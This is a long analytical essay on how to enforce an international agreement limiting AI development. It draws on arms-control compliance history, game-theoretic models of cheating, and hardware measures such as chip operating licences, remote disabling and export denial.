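The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty, because it had blocked inspections and would not meet to discuss the problem. Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

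The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded with reciprocal measures, known in international law as countermeasures. In March it withheld its regular data. In June it stopped sending notifications of its missiles' status and location, refused to share telemetry from test flights and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It offered to reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance.

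This was by far the quickest American response in the record, and the type of violation made it easier. Everyone could see that Russia had turned inspectors away, so officials had no secret source to protect and no test data to interpret. The response also needed no money from Congress and no help from allies. An agreement on chips could copy this response by listing in advance the information that a party may withhold when another refuses an inspection.

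The quick American response did not bring Russia back into compliance, however. Russia had already decided to do without American data, so it lost little when the United States stopped providing it. The treaty's limits still seem to have held fairly well. American officials judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, but not by enough to matter militarily.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Russia said afterwards it would not exceed the old limits as long as the United States stayed within them. By late 2026 no treaty had replaced New START, and neither country had inspected the other's strategic forces for more than six years.

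### Why Washington hesitated

Intelligence agencies often had good reason to withhold details. The United States did not publicly use the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, more than three years after finding Russia in violation, partly because details could have shown Russia how the United States had learned about the tests. The secrecy made it easier for Russia to keep denying the violation and left the public in allied countries with little evidence beyond U.S. statements.

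Reagan had sought the allies' support in an October 1985 letter to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, telling her that a "strong Allied consensus" would help to secure corrections from Moscow (Reagan 1985). He had trouble getting that consensus, partly because the toxin charges were doubtful. Roberts adds that allies also sometimes find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing violations. More evidence will not persuade allies who dispute it for that reason.

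Many charges also involved vague rules. In the ABM Treaty's first 15 years, most American complaints concerned grey areas, and the two countries settled a number of them by agreeing on more exact wording, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). That record fits Chayes and Chayes's expectation that most disputes would arise from ambiguity. Sometimes the measurements were also uncertain. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" breach of a limit on underground nuclear tests while his own experts still disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves.

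Officials who had clear evidence might still prefer a damaged treaty to none. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, made the most detailed attack on this attitude in "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?", published in the summer of 1983. Reagan's national security adviser sent it to him that October. The Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) contains a copy.

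Building on Iklé's article, Wallop argued that elected leaders avoid calling out a violation because the public may not believe them and because they would have to propose a more expensive and frightening alternative to the treaty. In his account, negotiations are always at a delicate stage, so it is never a good time to accuse the other side, and each ally can cite the others' reluctance to justify its own. The threats made when a treaty is signed then become "dead letters".

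As a description of the 1980s this holds up well. Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, needed more than two years to move from his first formal charges to any change in American forces. But Wallop went further. He doubted that any form of words would ever persuade Moscow to undo its military gains, and thought that arguments over compliance distracted Americans from building up their own forces. Within eight years the Soviet Union had destroyed its intermediate-range missiles, torn down the radar and signed a treaty to cut its largest weapons. (Wallop himself came back to the question of compliance. In 1988 he and 19 other senators urged Reagan to declare the radar a material breach.)

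The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured arms control, argued for restraint on the grounds that the United States could match or offset anything the Soviet Union was accused of, and that losing the treaties would do more harm than any of the alleged violations. Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's appointee as head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, admitted in 1985 that American security "has not yet suffered". Suspending the ABM Treaty in 1988 would have freed the Soviet Union to finish the radar.

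Restraint worked with the radar because the United States could watch it by satellite and could wait, since the radar was useless until it was finished. The United States could not see inside the biological laboratories, where Soviet scientists developed more weapons during the years of protest. Chip tampering would usually be more like the laboratories, because a hidden training run gains value every week and a protest would not stop it.

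The table shows the time from the first serious evidence available to American officials to their public finding of a violation, and from that finding to the first step that had adverse consequences for Moscow. For Sverdlovsk, the first interval starts with the outbreak.

| Case | First evidence | Public finding | First penalty | Evidence to finding | Finding to penalty | What Moscow then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
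| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984 | August 1988, refusal of new strategic treaties | 6 months | 4 years 7 months | Admitted the violation in October 1989 and began demolition in May 1990 |
| Biological weapons | April 1979 | January 1984 | None | 4 years 9 months | No penalty | Continued until 1992, when a new government admitted it |
| SALT II, SS-25 missile | February 1983 | January 1984 | November 1986, US forces exceed the limits | 11 months | 2 years 10 months | Kept deploying the missile |
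| INF Treaty, 9M729 missile | End of 2011 | July 2014 | December 2017, export ban on two firms | About 2 years 7 months | 3 years 5 months | Denied the violation and kept the missile |
| New START inspections | August 2022 | January 2023 | March 2023, US withholds data | Under 6 months | 2 months | Stayed out of the treaty until it expired |

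## Ending the agreement as the penalty

An injured state can stop keeping its own side of the agreement, a penalty that requires no court, vote or ally and that no veto holder can block. Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes a legal scholar who says that each government judges for itself whether that has happened, but must do so in good faith.

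Ending the agreement punishes a cheating state only if that state wanted the agreement to last. Russia already had its banned missile when the INF Treaty ended, so it lost little. An agreement to restrain AI could be different, because both sides might fear the race that would follow its collapse.

### What the first cheat can expect

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, modelled this choice. They propose enclosing a small security processor with each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip has computed or block forbidden work. In their model, two rival states or blocs have agreed to limit AI development, and either can cheat in secret. Once the other side finds out, it drops its own limits too. Both then race until one of them dominates or a catastrophe ruins both.

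Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The rest depends on three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with cooperation. A state with a U(W) of 2 values dominance twice as much as the existing balance of power.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for instance through a great-power war, catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it.
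- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that cheats first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe. Quick detection keeps it near 0.5, while a long head start raises it.

The first cheat can therefore expect

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

and the agreement holds while this product is below 1.

In their example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, a government gains from cheating only if its chance of winning exceeds 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74, which is odds of almost three to one. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56, and a modest head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

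| U(W) | P(doom) | Cheating pays if the first cheat's chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

With the values in the last row, the threat to end the agreement would fail even if the other side responded instantly, because a race at even odds is already worth more than cooperation.

The result is therefore only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Aarne and Petrie base their figure for P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They double this, partly because the survey did not ask about a race without any coordination. But deterrence depends on what political leaders believe, and researchers' answers are weak evidence of that. The figure for U(W) is a judgement. Aarne and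 Petrie note that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10. With U(W) at 5, a cheat with even odds would be deterred only if it put P(doom) above 0.6.

Aarne and Petrie also make an algebra slip. They state that cooperation is stable at any P(W|D) if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). But when P(W|D) is 1, its highest value, the inequality becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) has to exceed 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 0.33, not 0.67, so the agreement is more stable than they claim. Above 2, their threshold is too low, which is dangerous because an unstable agreement can appear stable. When U(W) is 4, for example, a P(doom) of 0.3 exceeds their threshold of 0.25, but any state with more than a 36% chance of winning would still gain by cheating. Their worked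 example uses the correct inequality, so the slip doesn't affect it.

### Whether the other side would really walk away

Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes cheating more tempting. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in their example drops from 0.74 to 0.61.

How bad it is to lose also affects whether the injured side would end the agreement. If losing is no better than catastrophe, an honest state that discovers cheating has no reason to stay in, because any chance of winning is better than certain defeat. But once losing is better than catastrophe, the honest state may prefer to accept defeat, and a cheat who expects this has little reason to fear being caught.

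In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower to work out when the threat to end the agreement is believable. In his main example, each country values a shared pause at 2.5, an unanswered breakout of its own at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and staying paused while the other advances at 0.6. The threat is believable here because an injured country gains 0.4 by restarting its programme. Restarting cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 comes to about 2.5, the value of complying.

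The threat fails when the race is too dangerous. Gan also tries a scenario in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. There the leader would sooner keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research the race has become survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4, when the monitoring it needs costs more than it is worth. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, a higher P(doom) always makes an agreement more stable. Gan's result suggests that this is true only up to a point, because the same danger that discourages cheating also discourages the answer to it. (His payoffs are illustrative, and he acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control.)

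The injured country must also act before the cheat's lead matters. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Deterring cheating then requires more intensive monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, the two countries stop finding that monitoring worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

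These figures are relevant to Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for a five-year US–China pause. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the plan's chip controls as making the deal "trustless", meaning that neither side could defect even if it wanted to. That would require safeguards that a state cannot defeat. If the safeguards only reveal tampering, the deal still depends on how quickly and willingly each side would respond.

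A notice period uses up some of that time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He is considering a country outside the agreement that suddenly catches up. Four months is too long when a member cheats, because the 300 chips with broken seals could finish three banned training runs before the other side was free to respond. In Gan's main example, a four-month delay would shorten the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to about four, judging by the catch-up times he reports.

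Negotiators could keep the notice period for ordinary withdrawals and let an injured party suspend its obligations at once. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows suspension, in whole or in part, after a material breach. But its standard procedure gives other parties at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency, so an agreement on chips should set its own deadline.

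### Chips that report and chips that refuse

How quickly the injured side can respond depends on what the safeguards do. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips produce proof of what they have run but don't restrict it. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size without safety checks. Changing those rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or a large share of the participating states.

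Under a verification-based agreement, a government that detects cheating can lift its own limits the same day, so the cheat's head start is short and P(W|D) stays close to 0.5. The drawback is what Aarne and Petrie call a compute overhang. Both sides own large numbers of unrestricted chips that they can turn to dangerous work immediately, so the agreement's collapse could start a very fast race.

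A ruleset prevents that sudden collapse because no state can change the rules alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave by producing new ones without the safeguards, but others would have time to notice. The danger is that a state could bypass the safeguards in secret. Opening chips by hand is slow, but a software flaw might let one state unlock many at once. The honest side would discover the cheating while its own chips still obeyed the rules. If changing the rules required every member's signature, the cheating state could also refuse to sign and keep its rival bound by them.

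Suppose that U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1 in both cases. If a quick response holds the cheat's chance of winning to 0.55, cheating is worth 0.74 and the agreement survives. If a bypass raises the chance to 0.8, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-based agreements to be more stable, provided the verification remains sound. They make an exception for a world where a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring decisive victory, since no response would be fast enough. They considered such a world implausible in 2025.

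An emergency release could narrow the difference. The chips might carry a rule, signed in advance, that frees one side's hardware after an agreed finding that the other side has tampered. However, a cheat would try to forge the finding, or block it if the agreement required consensus.

Negotiators could also shrink the overhang by leaving fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the existing chips and the factories that supply them, a country that broke out of the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accepted a shorter warning time in their draft, which preserves the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models.

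### More than two members

With two parties, each knows that the agreement ends if it does nothing about cheating. In a larger group, each member can hope that another will respond, and ending the agreement also punishes members that complied. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studied a many-country version of the prisoners' dilemma, in which every country gains by cheating but all lose if everyone does. In his analysis, a threat is believable only if the punishers would not do better collectively by forgiving the offender. By that test, an agreement without outside enforcement can sustain full cooperation only among a "small" number of countries. The limit depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

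Under the Vienna Convention, a country specially affected by a breach can suspend a treaty between itself and the offender alone. This works for tariffs, which a country can raise against one partner, but it works badly for limits on AI training. If the United States responded to a Chinese breach by training a model beyond the limits, it would also change its own position relative to India and Europe.

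A state that leaves may also find it harder to make other agreements. Averell Schmidt found, using all treaties registered with the United Nations, that the other members of an abandoned treaty ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that left over the next seven years. That figure averages all kinds of withdrawal, and the drop would probably be smaller for a government that left after proving a serious breach. If its evidence were secret or disputed, the drop might be as large as the average.

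### Answering a small breach

Aarne and Petrie treat any detected violation as the end of the agreement, although they recognise that real violations range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre. The threat to end the agreement is hard to believe for small breaches. With their example values and even odds, a race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 to each side, compared with 1 under the agreement, so the injured side loses 0.325 by ending it. If tampering with the 300 chips did that side 0.01 of harm, it would be giving up more than 30 times that amount to punish the offender.

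Automatic collapse would also let a single mistake by inspectors end the agreement. If they had a 2% chance each year of mistaking a bad repair for sabotage, the agreement would have an 18% chance of ending this way within ten years.

A proportionate response withdraws part of the agreement for a limited time. If the 300 chips completed one banned training run, the injured side might claim the right to one run of the same size, under inspection, and then return to the limits. But Iklé's objection applies, since a cheat who is caught only ends up level with its rival. If inspectors catch four tamperers in five and a response always follows, the cheat must lose at least 1.25 times what it gained for the response to deter tampering. Answering one dangerous training run with another also adds to the danger the agreement is meant to reduce.

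Taking something from the offender would be safer than ending the agreement. The offender could lose twice the computing it misused from its next annual allowance, accept permanent inspectors at the site and open its other data centres for a fixed period. Aarne and Petrie likewise suggest that a defector could rebuild trust through greater transparency and more intrusive inspections, because finding one secret data centre makes others seem likely. The offender has to agree to such terms, and it has reason to because the injured side could otherwise withdraw further from the agreement. That side might begin by withholding data, as the United States did under New START, and then lift its own training limit in stages. It might leave altogether only if the offender still refused or the breach was large enough to affect who wins a race.

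Each stage needs a deadline and a stated condition for returning to full compliance, so that an offender knows what it can still save. The agreement should also add up small breaches over several years.

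## Switching chips off remotely

If an injured party responds by lifting its own limits, the offender's chips keep running. Remote disabling would stop or slow them. Most proposals rely on an operating licence, which is like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. The chip works until the licence runs out, and someone other than the chip's owner decides whether to renew it.

### How a licence runs out

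Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out the simplest version he could devise. It uses firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls it. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The cycle then runs as follows:

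1. The owner loads a licence. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and whether the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before.
2. The chip records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
3. The allowance falls as the chip works.
4. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing.
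5. The owner applies to the regulator, which signs a renewal or declines to.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can apply for a licence by email and load the reply by hand.

The shorter the licences, the sooner the penalty takes effect. Suppose inspectors find the broken seals at the data centre with 20,000 chips, and the regulator stops signing licences that day. If licences last a week, every chip that still needs one to run stops within seven days. With licences that last three months, the 300 suspect chips could finish their banned 39-day training run first. Owners could also save up licences to use after a cutoff. Petrie therefore proposes that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

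A chip controlled by a shutdown command runs until the command arrives. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send one to a chip whose location is unknown and whose owner has shielded and disconnected it. Refusing a renewal avoids this problem because the chip stops unless a renewal arrives, so the regulator doesn't need to know where it is.

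Refusing to renew a licence is also an easier decision than ordering a shutdown, because somebody has to give the order and answer for it, whereas a licence lapses if officials do nothing. Snapback worked the same way for UN sanctions, which returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In the deterrence formula, the lapse of a licence should therefore have a higher r, the chance that a penalty follows detection, than any penalty that needs a vote.

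### Firmware, embedded switches and slower chips

Firmware is attractive because it could arrive soon. Petrie guessed in 2024 that engineers would need three months for a working demonstration and six for a sturdier version. He also guessed that makers could install it within a year, even on chips they had already sold. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features. But an owner with the right equipment could attack the hardware underneath. Petrie hoped that such attacks would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

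Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited the speed at which some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one model, and by May 2022 outsiders were offering a program that removed it completely. Petrie thinks a licence would be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. The episode is still a warning, because a software flaw can unlock every chip of the same type at almost no cost per chip.

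His 2025 design is meant to prevent that. It scatters thousands of circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and produces a random number. The owner passes these numbers to the authoriser, who signs licences valid only for those numbers. If a block's allowance runs out, its part of the chip stops and the results of the whole computation become useless.

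An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie would mix several kinds of block that depend on different cryptography, so that no single discovery would defeat them all. But his design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and he treats a government that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case.

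The blocks also have to be built into new chips, which take years to design and even longer to replace the chips already in use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 mechanisms and lists embedded off-switches among those that still need research and have no working prototype. He adds that a design spread across the chip's whole surface has no single protective shell.

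A milder scheme comes from a January 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. As Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence expires falls back to 1% of its performance. The report compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product through which customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor. A slowed chip could still accept a new licence and let its owner retrieve data. But 19,700 chips running at 1% would together match 197 chips at full speed, and could in principle finish the banned training run in about 59 days. To stop training, a treaty body would need a lower fallback speed or a limit on how many slowed chips could work together.

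In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated finer control on a model of Nvidia's A100 chip. They object to a complete shutdown because it also halts harmless work and creates a single point of failure, so they restricted parts of the chip's memory system instead. Cutting the available cache, a small fast store of data, to an eighth slowed the reading of a prompt by 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Adding delay to the cache slowed the writing much more than the reading. New settings took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second.

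This could serve as the partial penalty that Baker and colleagues wanted for ambiguous evidence. An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long, which would stretch a 39-day run to 195 days. But Ma and Forzani tested running finished models, not training them, so the effect on a training run could differ. They also assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, but a tamperer may have done so.

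### Chips that no longer obey

This is the main difficulty with remote disabling as a penalty for tampering. Once somebody has defeated a chip's safeguards, it may no longer count its work or check for a licence. The regulator's refusal would then stop the offender's untouched chips while the tampered ones carried on. (Some tampering would leave the licence check intact. An owner might have faked a chip's location, for instance, and nothing more.)

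The penalty can still deter if the offender has enough untouched chips to lose. Suppose the owner of 20,000 chips earns $2 an hour from each, or $17,520 a year per chip, and the regulator would refuse to license any of the untouched chips for one year. Inspectors catch four tamperers in five, as before. The chance that the regulator then refuses the licences is now 0.9, an optimistic figure that assumes officials only have to withhold a signature.

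| Tampered chips | Untouched chips | Loss if refused for a year | Expected loss (× 0.8 × 0.9) | Expected loss per tampered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19,700 | $345 million | $249 million | $828,000 |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | $315 million | $227 million | $114,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $175 million | $126 million | $12,600 |
| 20,000 | 0 | None | None | None |

If a year of secret work is worth five times the ordinary rental price, or $87,600 per chip, the threat deters an owner who would tamper with 300 or 2,000 chips, but not one who would tamper with about 2,500. It would deter the owner tampering with 300 chips even if r were only 0.25, because the expected loss would still be about $230,000 per tampered chip.

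A government may care less about rental income than about the model it could train. If it valued that model at $1 billion, an expected loss of $249 million would not deter it. If the key holder could also refuse licences for 180,000 other chips in the same country, the expected loss would rise to about $2.5 billion, but most of the harm would fall on companies not involved in the tampering.

The offender might also unlock the chips that the regulator had disabled. If this cost $3,000 per chip in labour and breakages, the owner of the 19,700 chips would rather pay $59 million than lose $345 million. The expected loss would fall to about $142,000 per tampered chip, which is still enough to deter tampering in this example. If a software flaw made unlocking nearly free, the penalty would disappear. Remote disabling is therefore a much stronger deterrent to an owner who has to open chips slowly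 by hand than to one who has found a software flaw that all the chips share.

It doesn't stop the tampered chips in either case. Someone still has to cut their power or take them away, which requires access to the building.

### Tractors in Chechnya and terminals at the front

Remote disabling has worked against thieves. In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer and sent some of them more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. The dealer's staff tracked the machines by GPS and locked them remotely, so the thieves could not start them in Chechnya.

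The theft had taken several weeks, so the lock came too late to save the machines for the dealer, but it removed most of their value. A local businessman told CNN that the thieves had found advisers to try to bypass the lock and could still make some money by selling the machines for parts. The advisers had some chance of success, because farmers in the United States had used unofficial software for years to get round John Deere's repair locks. The thieves had not expected the lock, whereas a government planning to tamper with chips would know about the licence beforehand and could attack that first.

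Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, faced a much stronger opponent. SpaceX does not sell terminals to Russia, but by early 2024 Ukraine was reporting that Russian troops had obtained them through other countries. Switching them off was awkward because Ukrainian and Russian units used identical terminals along a shifting front line, so blocking an area would have cut off both.

In late January 2026, after Russia began mounting terminals on attack drones, Ukraine's defence ministry appealed to SpaceX again. The company first stopped terminals from working while moving at high speed. Within about a week, it began refusing service in Ukraine to any terminal not on an approved list. Russian units lost connections they had used to direct troops and drones. In mid-February Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research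 group, thought the cutoff had probably helped.

Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost their connections. Russian forces looked for Ukrainians who would register terminals for them, and Ukrainian officials said the Russians were pressuring the families of prisoners of war to do so. Ukrainian hackers responded with a fake registration service, which they said collected details of more than 2,400 terminals. Russian units also resorted to less convenient alternatives, including radio links, cables and Russia's own satellites.

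The approved list worked for the same reason that Petrie prefers licences to commands. SpaceX didn't have to find the Russian terminals, because they stopped working unless somebody vouched for them. Russian troops had used the service for around two years before SpaceX acted, and acting took only about a week, so the delay came mostly from deciding what to do. Starlink also had an advantage that a chip licence would lack, because even a completely rebuilt terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, whereas a chip with its safeguards removed needs only electricity and cooling.

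### Who signs the renewal

The maker could act fastest, as SpaceX did, and already knows which chips it sold. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington research group CNAS, proposes letting either the maker or a regulator renew licences, which it compares to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Petrie would keep that decision away from makers, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity, but they could still deliver licences that a regulator had signed.

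A national regulator would suit domestic rules and export conditions. Under a treaty, however, the accused government might control the regulator and renew the licences of a company it was protecting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for a treaty body instead, which would set computing quotas and could pause AI development by withholding licences. If its members must agree before it refuses a renewal, this body would have the same problem as the Executive Council in the draft AI agreement. A rule modelled on snapback would ease that problem.

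States could also hold keys jointly. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. The number of signatures decides who can punish whom:

| Signatures a licence needs | Can an accused state renew its own licences? | Can a single rival stop its chips? |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own | Yes | No |
| The state's own and one rival's | No | Yes |
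| Any six from a group of nine states | Only with five others | No, four must refuse |

If the United States and China each had to sign for the other's chips, either could impose the penalty alone, without a finding or a vote. Each could also halt the other's AI industry during a dispute over Taiwan, so neither is likely to accept the arrangement. Requiring six of nine signatures gives more protection against abuse, but an offender would escape the penalty if five other members kept signing for it. Ansari rates joint control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled who would hold the keys and what should happen when a keyholder fails to reply. A state that makes its own chips can also build in its own keys, so other governments would have to inspect its designs and factories before relying on any of these arrangements.

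A government that won't let a rival block licence renewals might still let it monitor them. A chip could accept a licence only with proof that it appeared in a log both sides could read. Web browsers such as Chrome already apply a similar rule to the certificates that identify websites. The rival would see if 300 chips that their owner had declared broken were still receiving licences, or if working chips had stopped needing them. Whoever ran the log could still block a renewal by refusing to make an entry, so there would have to be several logs, and proof from any one would be enough. Petrie also suggests that security blocks could keep a record of the computations they have allowed.

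Watching the chips raises d, the chance of detection, but does not change r. Two states that distrust each other may not agree to anything more than this, and they would then need some other penalty as well.

### The kill-switch dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to fit within American export limits. The regulator cited calls by members of Congress for tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such features. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement opposing them. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, quotes the statement's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," in *The Chip Security Act*.

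Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He recalled the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw. The danger is real, but it depends on the design. Someone who steals the key to a shutdown command can switch off other people's chips, whereas stealing the key that signs licences lets the thief keep chips running without permission, which defeats the penalty but doesn't harm honest owners.

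An attacker who wanted to cause an outage under a licence system would have to destroy the keys or cut off the authoriser until the licences ran out. To guard against this, Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences last several days, so that officials have time to send renewals by satellite or courier. Flaws in the security blocks could also stop chips by accident, but he thinks engineers can control that risk with the tests they use on other parts of a chip.

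CNAS answers the charge that operating licences are a back door by saying that they need no secret access and no monitoring of what users do. This addresses the fear of spying, but not the fear that a foreign government will withhold licences to win a trade dispute. Ansari thinks politics is the main obstacle because many states would not accept a foreign government having that much power over them. A treaty could limit refusal to listed violations and require several signatures, but buyers would still have to trust the key holders to respect the list in a crisis.

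Hospitals, banks and researchers may depend on the same data centre as the offender. In the broken-seals example, the owner rents out its chips, so refusing licences for all 19,700 untouched chips would mostly hurt customers. The regulator could instead slow the chips, give customers a few weeks to move, or exempt essential services. Each concession also helps the offender, which could prepare during the notice period or move its own work onto the exempt chips. Since customers can't easily check the owner's seals, a sensible rule would first refuse licences for the offender's own workloads and extend the refusal only if the offender would not cooperate.

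Chipmakers also fear losing sales. After the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia asked suppliers to stop work on it. This is some evidence that a company can lose customers over mere talk of remote control, although the Chinese government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and might have discouraged the purchases anyway. Petrie and CNAS reply that licences could increase sales, because a government might allow exports of chips it can disable to countries where it would otherwise ban them. Such chips would appeal most to buyers who had no good alternative.

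Congress has so far avoided the question of remote shutoff. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, deals with chips' locations. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill also told the Commerce Department to assess whether further mechanisms were needed, including slowdowns or a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the bill can order a study of kill switches without requiring them. But the study would give China's regulator some grounds for suspicion.

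The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that this version required neither location-tracking technology nor remote shutdown. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared the bill in December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

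Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's location requirements, though they never put this in writing.

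Knowing that a chip has reached the wrong country would not let anyone switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would require operating licences for advanced processors, and each chip would have to check its licence before it connected.

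## Cutting off the supply of new chips

A government can refuse to let an offender have more chips, even if it can't stop the ones the offender already has. This works even if the offender has removed every safeguard, because it applies to chips the offender doesn't yet own.

The offender can still use its existing data centres to train any model it could have trained before the cutoff, but it loses ground to rivals whose stock keeps growing. Suppose a state holds one unit of computing power and the rest of the world holds four. If the others triple their stock each year while the state gains nothing, they hold 36 units after two years, and the state's share of the total drops from 20% to under 3%.

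Real growth is a little slower. According to *AI chips*, a collection of databases and short analyses from the research institute Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Some chips also fail. While Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost in a year, which is probably too high because some faulty chips work again after a repair. With these figures, the others end up with 27 units and the denied state with 0.83, a ratio of 33 to 1. Nearly all of the denied state's relative decline comes from the others' growth.

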